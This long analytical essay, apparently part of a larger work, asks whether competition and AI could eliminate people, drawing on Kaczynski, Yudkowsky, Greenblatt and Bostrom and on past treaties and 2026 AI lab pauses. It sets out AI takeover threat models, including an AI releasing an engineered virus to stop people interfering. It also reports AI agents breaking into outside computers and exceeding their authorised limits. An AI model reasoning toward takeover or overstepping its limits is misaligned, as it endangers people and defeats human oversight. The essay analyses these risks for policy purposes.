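Factories and data centres in space would not heat the Earth if they used their energy there, but Balbi and Lingam note that sending extra solar power down to the surface would add to the warming. Machines in space are also hard to cool, because in a vacuum they can lose heat only by radiating it. At room temperature, a flat radiator gives off about 840 watts per square metre, counting both faces, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need a radiator of about 1.2 square kilometres.

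Nachtrieb and Smith expect companies to move into space as energy demand grows, and report that SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would profit from the move. But competition might keep industry on Earth. A company that stays avoids the cost of rockets and keeps all the profit from its power stations, while everyone shares the heat. Unless space became cheaper, governments would have to limit or tax heat released on Earth. They could also reflect more sunlight, but that would leave less for crops and solar panels.

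### Whether sparing people is cheap

Industry in space could eventually block the Earth's sunlight. In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with solar collectors. The Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, so the collectors' owners would lose almost no energy by leaving a gap for it. Some technologists conclude that superintelligent machines would leave the Earth alone.

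The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects this conclusion. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he observes that the same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it. Nobody gives up even a tiny amount for something they do not want. People could not buy the sunlight either, unless they could use it to make something worth more to the machines than the sunlight. Yudkowsky stresses that the comparison refutes only the argument that machines would spare Earth because they would lose so little by doing so. It does not settle whether they would want to keep people alive, though he doubts that they would.

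He doesn't expect machines to be content with a little sunlight. If OpenAI built an AI that went to live in the woods with one solar panel, he argues, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Companies keep the systems that work hardest on difficult problems because those bring in the most money, and he thinks this selection would produce machines that want all the sunlight.

Ryan Greenblatt thinks machines might spare people because doing so would take little time and few resources. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the machines' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. It would also use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. A machine that cared about people even slightly might accept that loss. It might also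 keep people alive in exchange for something from others, such as aliens it met later who cared about people. Greenblatt puts the chance that machines would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at perhaps 85%, while one commenter put it no higher than 10 to 15%. Even a machine with such a motive might boil the oceans and keep people in shelters, because that would set it back less than sparing the Earth.

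Another reader, replying to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, objected that caring slightly about something does not mean spending a little on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends her whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. The reader added that a billionth of all the resources within reach might be a galaxy, which a machine could find many uses for. Greenblatt answered that he meant a willingness to give up a small share of resources even when that share is large in absolute terms. He thinks most people would not kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy.

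Greenblatt accepts that an AI's slight concern for people would fail to protect them in some cases. The AI might be impatient or never get round to acting on its concern. Or several AI systems might be in an industrial race in which any that spared people would fall too far behind. The race is the case that matters for the selection argument, and how far a system would fall behind depends on how fast industry is growing.

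Suppose two groups of AI systems own equal amounts of industry, which doubles every month. If one group stops expanding for a month to build shelters for people, it ends up half the size of its rival. If industry grows by only 30% a year, the same pause leaves it about 2% smaller. Once both groups have spread through the solar system, leaving sunlight for the Earth slows a group far less. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. If growth depends on income and continues at about 30% a year, a group that gives up that share of its income will take more than five billion years to fall to half its rival's size.

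Kindness could therefore be a severe competitive disadvantage while industry is still on Earth and growing very fast, but hardly any disadvantage later. People who survived the early years would still need somebody who wanted to keep them alive.

### Killing by a ruling group

A government with AI soldiers could kill people it no longer needed without asking other people to do it. Nazi Germany killed people partly because it considered them useless to the state. From January 1940, its doctors gassed about 70,000 patients from asylums and hospitals, choosing whom to spare partly by their ability to work. Officials calculated how much food the state would save. In August 1941, Bishop Clemens August von Galen warned in a sermon that the same reasoning would allow the state to kill disabled soldiers and worn-out workers. Hitler ordered a halt three weeks later, but doctors continued to kill patients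 more discreetly, by starvation and injection.

Galen appealed to the self-interest that Kaczynski describes. That self-interest gave the patients some protection, but not enough. It would give even less protection against a government that did not need workers or soldiers and had no reason to fear their anger.

Most mass killings have had little to do with usefulness. The Nazis murdered Jewish workers whom their own arms factories needed. The Khmer Rouge killed doctors and engineers in Cambodia, where between 1.5 and 2 million people, at least about a fifth of the population, died in less than four years. In Rwanda in 1994, at least half a million people were murdered in about a hundred days. The killers in all three cases acted out of hatred, fear or ideology. Machines could make such killing faster, but they wouldn't create those motives.

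A government might kill people for their land, a motive closer to the selection argument. Yudkowsky points out that European settlers sometimes gained more by taking Native Americans' land than by trading with them. A government might similarly want the land under a city for data centres. But it could usually move the inhabitants, and it would gain little by killing them if their upkeep took only 2% of its output. Killing them would also risk retaliation. A reader who replied to Greenblatt noted that foreign governments often impose sanctions on regimes that kill even a few thousand people.

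Rulers would presumably spare themselves and those close to them, so this kind of killing could reduce the population enormously without causing extinction. Other countries could stop it, and so could officials if using the weapons still required their cooperation.

### Killing by AI systems

AI systems might also kill people on their own initiative. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that they would not have to be more intelligent than people to do this. Systems of roughly human ability could outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they worked together.

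*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that usefulness would not protect anyone, because for almost any goal a superintelligence might have, there are more efficient means than happy, healthy and free people. On this view, a system might need people for some tasks at first, but would eventually find a more efficient replacement. As with Kaczynski's organisations, having no use for people is not in itself a reason to kill them.

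A stronger motive for killing is that people might interfere by switching off a power station, firing missiles or building a competing AI. One reader replying to Greenblatt argued that a system only slightly more capable than humanity would have good reason to release an engineered virus as soon as robots could keep its machines running. Greenblatt replied that mass killing would provoke a response, and that the system might do better to gain control slowly. He expects more deaths if the AI systems that take over are weaker, since a very powerful one would have little to fear from people. If many systems go rogue in different circumstances, at least one is also more likely to benefit from a massacre.

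Such an attack could kill billions within months. The victims would include the most useful people, such as the engineers who knew how to shut the system down, and their usefulness might even make them targets. Tightly controlling laboratories that can make viruses would help prevent such an attack, as would keeping power stations and chip factories dependent on human workers.

Greenblatt's estimates assume that AI systems have already taken effectively all power against their developers' intentions. In that case, he expects about half of all people to die on average and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%:

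- Industrial expansion has a 15% chance of causing extinction, and kills about 30% of people on average.
- If industry does not kill everyone, the takeover itself kills about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.
- A deliberate wish to kill people has a 4% chance of causing extinction, and about an 8% chance of causing deaths on a very large scale.

The average combines very different outcomes. Most people survive in many of them, and everyone dies in a quarter. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. He also counts some fates as deaths that others might not, such as a machine altering people's minds so much against their will that they become different people. His estimates don't cover how likely a takeover is, and he did not try to calculate deaths from competition. The largest share of the deaths he estimates comes from industry, which kills people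 as a side effect.

### Fewer births

South Korean women now have about 0.75 children on average, while a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. If South Korea's rate spread worldwide and lasted, each generation would be little more than a third the size of the one before. After five generations, or about 150 years, a population of eight billion would fall below 50 million.

It is unclear whether losing their usefulness would make people have fewer children. People without incomes may postpone having children or decide they cannot afford any, and births fell in the United States during the Depression. Some people might prefer the company of machines to starting a family. But South Korea's birth rate fell while its workers became more productive. One reason economists give for such declines is that a parent with a well-paid job gives up more income by staying at home. If machines did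 all the work and everyone had enough to live on, parents would have more time for children.

Natural selection also works against a permanent decline. Some groups, such as the Amish, have many children and raise them to want large families too. The Amish have doubled about every twenty years. If enough of its children stay in the community, such a group will eventually make up most of the population, and total numbers will grow again. This would not happen if large families could no longer get land or food, or if somebody prevented them from having children. Otherwise, a government worried about falling births would have several generations to help parents with money and housing.

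### What selection can do without another cause

Losing their usefulness could kill people most directly by leaving them unable to afford what they need to live. Only those with no property and no one to support them would die this way, and it could happen without anyone wanting them dead.

Heat would also result from competition, but this competition favours fast growth rather than usefulness to any particular beneficiary. Warming of 12°C would kill a surgeon whom every hospital wants to hire along with her unemployed neighbours. Heat would kill large numbers of people only if energy use on Earth kept growing for decades and governments failed to limit it.

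To kill people who are no longer useful, somebody would also have to fear them, hate them or want what they have. Falling births could eliminate people too, but only if they had small families for many generations, and selection favours people who have larger ones.

Premise 4 is therefore too strong as a general rule. People may survive after an organisation stops maintaining them if they have land, savings or another organisation to support them. If they have none of these, withdrawing support could be enough to kill them.

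## How institutions could weaken the selection

According to Kaczynski's premise 5, no collective decision can stop competition from eliminating people. This is a version of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and changes society regardless of what people want. Jacques Ellul and Lewis Mumford came close to treating technology as a force that uses people as parts. Later scholars objected that anyone who studies a single invention closely finds people arguing, getting things wrong and making choices.

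The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, tried in 2015 to reconcile the two views. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that new technology only opens a door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A country can ignore a new weapon while its neighbours do, but once one of them adopts it and benefits, the others have to copy it or risk losing their land.

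Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose rulers, in his account, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them to stop making guns. Japan then went without guns for about two centuries. In 1853 an American commodore arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. Within 15 years a revolution had installed a government determined to modernise. Competition forced Japan to modernise because modern ships and guns gave a decisive advantage, the Americans could bring them to Japan, and the gap had been growing for two hundred years. If any of these conditions had been missing, Japan could have stayed as it was. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that the pressure also varies over time, because leaders adopt foreign technology faster when competition between states makes them fear attack or coercion.

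Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* names three things that could free people from competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination between states, or weapons that favour defence so heavily that a community can ignore its rivals. If each has a 50% chance of arising when the ones before it have failed, there is a 12.5% chance that none will. Assadi thinks that if none does, competition would probably lead to a world that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a world need not eliminate people. Farming spread because it fed more people per hectare, which let farmers drive hunter-gatherers off their land, and the human population grew enormously even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed.

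Competition among states seems weaker today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and these countries have not collapsed. Assadi suggests that rich countries can survive such choices, and that technology changes too quickly for selection to eliminate institutions that suit it badly. If so, selection among states may be strongest after a singularity, when progress has slowed again.

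### What restraint costs

If keeping one person in modest comfort costs $10,000 a year, supporting 8.2 billion people would cost $82 trillion, or about 70% of a world output of roughly $117 trillion. If output grew a hundredfold while the population and the prices of necessities stayed the same, the cost would fall to 0.7% of output. If those prices rose tenfold instead, it would be 7%.

Even a small burden can matter if it slows growth year after year. Suppose two societies start out equal and one grows at a rate *g*, while the other gives up a fraction *φ* of that growth to look after people. After *t* years, the second society's size relative to the first is

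e^(−*φgt*).

The table uses a growth rate of 30%.

| Growth given up | Relative size after 25 years | Relative size after 100 years | Years until it is a tenth of its rival's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 74% | 770 |
| 3% | 80% | 41% | 260 |
| 10% | 47% | 5% | 77 |

These figures assume continuous growth. If growth compounds once a year instead, the first society in the table has 79% of its rival's size after a century and the last has 10%. A century of continuous growth would multiply the rival's economy about ten trillion times, which could not happen on Earth. If energy use grew at the same rate, the heat would make the planet uninhabitable in about 30 years, and by then a society that gave up 10% of its growth would still be about 40% of its rival's size.

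The table also assumes that restraint takes the same percentage of growth for ever. That is too pessimistic if support costs a fixed sum. Suppose a society starts with output *Y*₀, spends *U* on upkeep every year and reinvests the rest, while its rival reinvests everything. Its output then grows at *g*(*Y* − *U*), and its size relative to its rival approaches

1 − *U*/*Y*₀

and never falls below it. If the race started today, with upkeep at 70% of output, the society that supported its people would fall to 30% of its rival's size and stay there. If the race started after a tenfold increase in output, it would keep 93%, and after a hundredfold increase 99.3%. Supporting people is therefore a serious handicap at the beginning and a trivial one later, provided that the price of necessities does not rise with output. If it does, upkeep takes a fixed share of output and the gap widens every year,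 as in the table.

A smaller society is safe if its rival cannot conquer it or buy what it lives on. If a defender can hold out against ten times its own resources, a society 74% the size of its rival is safe from conquest, but one 5% the size is not. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, and found that extra spending by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, adding soldiers along a long border eventually closes the gaps an invader could use. If this holds, small societies would be safer in a very rich world, at least against these two kinds of attack. They would also have to stop foreign companies from buying up their farmland and power stations.

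### Property and shared ownership

Hanson has argued that people should rely less on machines' values and more on sharing a legal system with them. Machines that trade with one another need secure property and enforceable contracts. If some of them seized a retired couple's shares, every other owner would have reason to worry, so the machines might leave the couple alone even without caring about them.

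But a legal system can take one group's property and still protect everyone else's. Henry VIII took the land of England's monasteries between 1536 and 1540, and the gentry who bought much of it kept their own estates. Bostrom expects that a more productive group could also persuade governments to pass laws in its favour. The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks it is contradictory to imagine AI dominating everything while property law stays the same, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. People could make themselves harder to single out by owning the same kind of shares in the same companies as everyone else. If a court cancelled a pension fund's stake in a power station, lenders would doubt the other owners' stakes too. A machine would then have more to lose by taking people's property, though it might still do so if it gained enough.

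Property also protects only those who have some. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, use the Gini index, on which 0 means that everyone has the same amount and 1 means that one person has everything. In the United States, the index is 0.42 for incomes, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for holdings of publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. The poorer half have about half of their wealth in houses, which would contribute little to production in an automated economy. If machines did all the work, Trammell and Patel think the index for incomes might reach 0.95, even if all owners saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Poor countries could not catch up by offering cheap labour, so most would stay about as far behind as they started.

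A government could avoid this by giving every citizen shares in a public fund, as Norway in effect does with its oil money, and banning their sale. Selection would still reduce the fund's share of the economy. If the fund earned 10% a year and paid out half, it would be about 130 times as large after a century. A company that earned the same return and reinvested all of it would be almost 14,000 times as large, so a fund that started out the same size as the company would end up about 1% as large. The fund's owners would still be far richer than before. Secure property rights change what is selected only by making theft unprofitable, but they let people survive losing the competition, as long as somebody enforces them. Zvi notes in *Dos Capital* that Trammell and Patel assume the world will go on supporting human life.

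### Taxes and transfers

Taxes can change which companies grow. Suppose two companies each earn $100 million, and one spends $10 million of it looking after people it does not need. Taxing the other company $10 million would remove its advantage, and paying that money to the first would put the first ahead. Bostrom proposes the same treatment for minds that give up consciousness and leisure to work more efficiently. He prefers a tax to a ban because the economy could still use such minds where they are most productive.

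He also considers why people would not voluntarily pay for what they value. A million people may all want human life to continue into the distant future, but each contribution makes a negligible difference, so each person spends the money on something else. A tax requires everyone who wants the result to help pay for it.

Owners can avoid a national tax by moving their machines abroad, and a country that taxes heavily may grow more slowly. Trammell and Patel therefore conclude that only a worldwide tax on capital, with much higher rates for the rich, could prevent extreme inequality. The economist Brian Albrecht disputes parts of their argument. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he says the debate conflates several questions, including who actually pays a tax. For example, if a tax on robots leads companies to build fewer of them, everyone who buys what robots make will pay part of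 it.

A single country could still help its people by taxing rents from farmland, mines and sunlight, which owners cannot move abroad. These rents would rise as machines competed for the same resources, so the tax would bring in more just as people needed more support. The calculations above also suggest that a rich country could pay for its people's upkeep without falling far behind other countries, if necessities stayed cheap.

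Evasion may be harder to deal with. In *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, Hanson suggests that when early humans adopted rules against violence and bullying, those who were good at secretly breaking them often did best. Similarly, a tax on ruthless companies favours the ruthless company with the best tax lawyers. Taxes on things that are hard to hide, such as land and electricity, are harder to evade.

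### Legal rights for AI systems

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed letting AI systems own property, make contracts and go to court. Without such rights, a system with aims of its own has no lawful way to pursue them and can expect people to switch it off or retrain it, so each side has a reason to strike first.

Suppose a system has a 50% chance of seizing property worth $100 million, and people will delete it if it fails. If it owns nothing, the attempt is worth $50 million on average. If it has a lawful business worth $200 million, the attempt gives it an even chance of ending up with $300 million or with nothing. That averages $150 million, less than the business is already worth, so the system does better by leaving people alone. If it also sells to people, it would lose customers by killing them.

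This protection weakens as machines grow stronger. If the same attempt had a 95% chance of success, it would be worth $285 million, more than the business. Property rights would also let machines buy land and collect the rent, which in Korinek's model can leave people to starve.

The law could grant AI systems only some rights, letting them keep their earnings, sign contracts and sue while reserving farmland, water and some energy for people. Bostrom points out that robots with property could leave people better off if they added more to total resources than they took, even though people's share of the total fell. He also lists limits on what such machines may own as one way to protect people.

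Legal rights change selection by favouring AI systems that trade and keep their promises. They may also speed it up, because a system that keeps its profits can rent servers and pay for copies of itself. This moves AI towards an ecosystem scenario, which the next proposal is meant to prevent.

### Control of AI reproduction

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who warned about evolvable AI in PNAS, want people to have complete central control over how AI systems reproduce, which would keep AI in the breeder scenario. For example, a developer might need a licence for every new version, and data centres might refuse to run unlicensed copies.

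Exact copying would weaken selection, because selection needs variation. Computers can check a copy against the original before running it, and Bostrom notes that a machine's instructions could be encrypted so that any random change would make them useless. But he doubts that preventing new variants would be enough. Systems also change by learning, gaining new abilities and exchanging parts, and nobody can predict all the results. Preventing every dangerous variant might require a society that forbade experiments. Some people would also choose ruthless competition even if every copy were exact. He would use such controls only alongside other measures, for instance in a law against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

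Unlike animal breeders, who cannot bring back an extinct breed, AI developers can reinstall an earlier model. Assadi suggests that people could reset AI systems to an earlier state if their goals drifted. In a close race, however, the earlier model may be too weak to compete, so a company that reinstalls it needs some assurance that its rivals will do the same.

Limits on copying can also slow selection. In the earlier example, AI-run firms grew at 30% a year and other firms at 3%, so AI-run firms went from 1% of the economy to half of it in about 20 years. If licences held the growth of AI-run firms to 6% a year, the same change would take about 160 years. That would give people several generations to build up savings and change the law.

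Complete control would end blind selection among AI systems but not selection by their owners. It would protect people like Kaczynski's surveyor only if the licensing authority also considered how the new systems would affect such people.

### AI that competes for its owners

People could use AI to compete for them instead of restraining competition. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described what he called the strategy-stealing assumption, the assumption that people with similar resources and equally capable AI could follow any plan a ruthless AI system might use to gain influence. Under this assumption, if people started with 90% of the world's resources, they would end up with about 90% of the influence over its future.

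On this view, kindness does not have to be a competitive disadvantage, because people can postpone acting on it. Suppose a woman wants to leave a fortune to a children's hospital. Her AI system can invest all of it as aggressively as a system whose only goal is growth, and pay for the hospital in fifty years. Both fortunes grow at the same rate, so selection favors neither aim, even though competition is as fierce as before.

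People have to buy food before they can invest, though, and if its price rises with output, this spending sets them back further every year. They also need clean air and a habitable climate, but a system with no interest in people could release unlimited heat or threaten to poison the air. People who own nothing have no money for their AI to invest.

In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that even if people solved the problem of making AI do what they want, good values might lose to "locust-like" ones that pursue growth for its own sake. Whenever something good can be given up for more power, those who give it up may be more likely to win. One reader who discussed the talk thought that doing nothing about systems with such values might reduce the future's expected value by about 20%, and that the danger would be greater if weapons in space favour the attacker.

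The woman's plan also depends on her AI keeping her aim for fifty years. If it builds better successors, and each has a 1% chance of dropping the hospital in favour of growth, the aim's chance of surviving 70 successors is 0.99^70, or just under half. People would need to check each successor before handing over control, but a competitor that skipped the checks would save time.

### A single authority

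Bostrom thinks that if competition would otherwise destroy what people value, only a singleton could prevent that in the long run. A country can tax and regulate the companies inside its borders, but selection continues between countries. A country that expects to fall behind might also give up its protections early. A singleton has no outside rival, so selection between states ends and it can keep spending resources on people indefinitely. It can also decide how much competition to allow within its borders.

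A singleton, meaning a world order with one decision-making authority at the top, could take forms other than a conventional world government. Bostrom's examples include a democratic federation, a lasting alliance of great powers, a superintelligent machine and even a moral code that people everywhere enforced. A singleton might interfere very little in daily life, but it would have to prevent any company or machine inside it from becoming strong enough to overthrow it, which would require some surveillance and the power to act.

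That power also makes it dangerous. Bostrom warns that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. Nobody could flee abroad, no foreign army could defeat it, and it would have no rivals to fall behind if its economy failed. Dictators now die eventually, but Assadi notes that medicine may one day stop ageing, and that AI systems could preserve a ruler's values and enforce them indefinitely. A dictator with machines to do the work and the policing would not need people, and those people would have no other authority to turn to. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Brian Tomasik (2013) adds that ending large-scale competition would probably not end suffering.

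Some people would rather keep the competition. In *Earth: A Status Report*, Hanson accepts that his descendants will go on competing and that evolution will change their values as the world changes. Someone who shares this attitude has little reason to risk a permanent tyranny to limit competition, and much less than someone who expects competition to kill most people.

A narrower arrangement could keep most of the benefit at less risk. The main powers could agree on a single rule, that every state must set aside enough land and energy to keep its people alive, and otherwise govern themselves. This would remove any advantage a state could gain by starving its citizens, without putting every state under a central ruler. Assadi identifies two familiar obstacles to such bargains. Each side may hide what it is doing, and neither can bind itself for the future. Better lie detection might help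 with the first, and AI systems built to carry out an agreement might help with the second if each side could inspect them. A coalition strong enough to punish every violation would still have some of a world government's power, so its members would need ways to check one another.

They might also have to agree early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines history running ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. It recommends spreading data centres and chip production across several democratic countries now, so that no single group can seize control later. This makes a global tyranny less likely but also leaves more competitors who have to keep any bargain they make.

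## How well institutions have restrained competition so far

Kaczynski bases premise 5 on the claim that selection guarantees organisations will not sacrifice an advantage for the common good. But governments and companies have sometimes agreed to give up something profitable or powerful. If they kept such agreements for decades without losing out to rivals, his claim is wrong. The strength of this evidence depends on how much they gave up, whether anyone could detect cheating, and who punished those who broke the rule.

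### Refrigerants and cloning

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that cooled refrigerators and propelled hairspray. Chemists had warned since 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Manufacturers gave up a cheap and reliable product, but they could develop substitutes. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, could hope to sell substitutes at higher prices. Rich countries also paid poorer ones billions of dollars to convert their factories.

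Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty. A country that refused to join therefore lost suppliers and customers. Without this restriction, it might have taken over the market its rivals had abandoned. Eventually every country joined.

Some factories cheated in secret, but scientists could detect their emissions in the atmosphere. Emissions of one of the gases, CFC-11, rose after 2012 although countries reported almost no production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, where investigators found factories still making insulating foam with CFC-11. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

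Efforts to prevent human reproductive cloning also look like a success. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, dozens of countries made it a crime to clone a baby. Nobody has since produced convincing evidence of a cloned child, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. No international inspectors look for clones, and the United Nations declaration against human cloning is not binding. Enforcement is up to national courts and medical regulators, which can be severe. A court sent the Chinese scientist He Jiankui to prison for three years after he revealed in 2018 that he had edited the genes of human embryos and that twins had been born.

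But hardly anyone gave up much by not cloning people. Most cloned animal embryos died, few parents wanted a clone, and a country with a thousand cloned children would be no richer or stronger than its neighbours. The ban has faced almost no competitive pressure, so it is weak evidence about premise 5. The Montreal Protocol is better evidence because CFCs were worth a lot of money, but Kaczynski could reply that substitutes made them inexpensive to give up.

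### Germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. The United States gave up little by joining. It had already renounced such weapons in 1969, partly because they were unreliable in battle and its nuclear weapons deterred attack. The Soviet Union also joined, and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff.

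The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for routine inspections. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and foreign governments could not prove otherwise. They learned how large the Soviet weapons programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

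Enforcement was as weak as detection. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Members later negotiated an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and expose American companies' secrets.

The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons and nobody stopped it, as Kaczynski would have predicted of a powerful state. But it gained very little. It collapsed in 1991 without having used the weapons to win anything, and the countries that complied were no worse off. Restraint is a competitive disadvantage only if cheats gain enough to outgrow or defeat those who comply. A secret AI programme could be more rewarding than a secret stock of anthrax, because its owner could use it every day to make money, design weapons and build better AI.

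### Nuclear weapons

A state that gives up nuclear weapons may lose its best protection against invasion. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, let five states keep their bombs, while the other members promised not to build any. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Taiwan and South Korea ended their programmes under American pressure.

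Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the nuclear material of countries in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They missed Iraq's secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, but in 1992 they found evidence that North Korea had extracted more plutonium than it had declared. Detection alone did not stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

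The main enforcers have been nuclear-armed great powers, above all the United States, which could promise its allies protection and threaten to withdraw it. Germany and Japan have prospered for decades under that protection. Ukraine and Libya fared worse. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for security assurances, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine had never had full control of the warheads, so it is unclear whether keeping them would have deterred Russia. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later rebels overthrew its ruler with NATO's help. The family that rules North Korea, which built nuclear weapons, is still in power.

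The United States and the Soviet Union also limited their own arsenals. They watched each other by satellite, later sent inspectors to each other's bases, and enforced the limits by threatening to build more. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. Each country could still destroy the other after these cuts, so neither became vulnerable to conquest. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026.

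Nuclear restraint has lasted for more than half a century, though it has never been complete. It shows that states sometimes give up an advantage, but it relied on protection from states that kept their own nuclear weapons. An agreement to limit AI would have a similar problem if the leading powers exempted themselves. AI would also be harder to inspect than a reactor, because satellites can reveal a large data centre but not what its computers are doing.

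### What AI companies gave up in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy that sets out which safeguards its models need, dropping a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what premise 5 predicts, since the company made its caution depend on its competitive position.

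Six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic suspended its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models after another agent gained internet access on 20 September.

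That pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI said on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October with tighter security and no internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had promised to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have needed to know sooner that training had resumed.

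Outside checks remain limited. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified this. If evaluators with inside access cannot yet confirm a repair, competitors have even less reason to trust one another's promises.

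OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in September. This could have cost the company sales, but like the airlines in Boudry and Friederich's example, it also had commercial reasons to be careful. Few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI could keep selling the previous model.

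Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed three further measures in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier": letting independent evaluators work inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first, and Altman promised OpenAI would match it. Evaluators would make cheating easier to detect, but neither company promised to slow down on its own.

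Both men published further calls for caution on 30 November, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report on the Chinese response. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of a Chinese national advisory committee on AI, said development mattered most and wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. Such rules could prevent accidents without slowing the competition that worries Kaczynski.

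### What governments have enforced

In September, President Donald Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. Trump has since said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. SI, or superintelligence, is his administration's preferred name for AI. Some members of Congress disagree with him, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who in November called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence.

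The European Union has more power over companies. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company might risk the fine if it expected to earn more by breaking a rule, but the Commission can also order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

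These powers cover only models offered in Europe, and they do not stop a company from using a model to replace its staff. Competition has also affected European law. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027 at the earliest, partly to reduce the burden on business. Still, a union of 27 countries can impose the same penalty on every company that wants to sell there, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules did.

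### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China could do the most to ease international competition over AI. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. Their talks did not cover American limits on chip exports to China, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The two governments held their first AI dialogue that month as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They then agreed on another round in November and on a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

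In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. The two countries scheduled the next round for 27 November, Taiwan's 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Even if the meeting went as planned, exchanging warnings and testing methods would not require either country to give up an advantage.

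The warning channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He said that America is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

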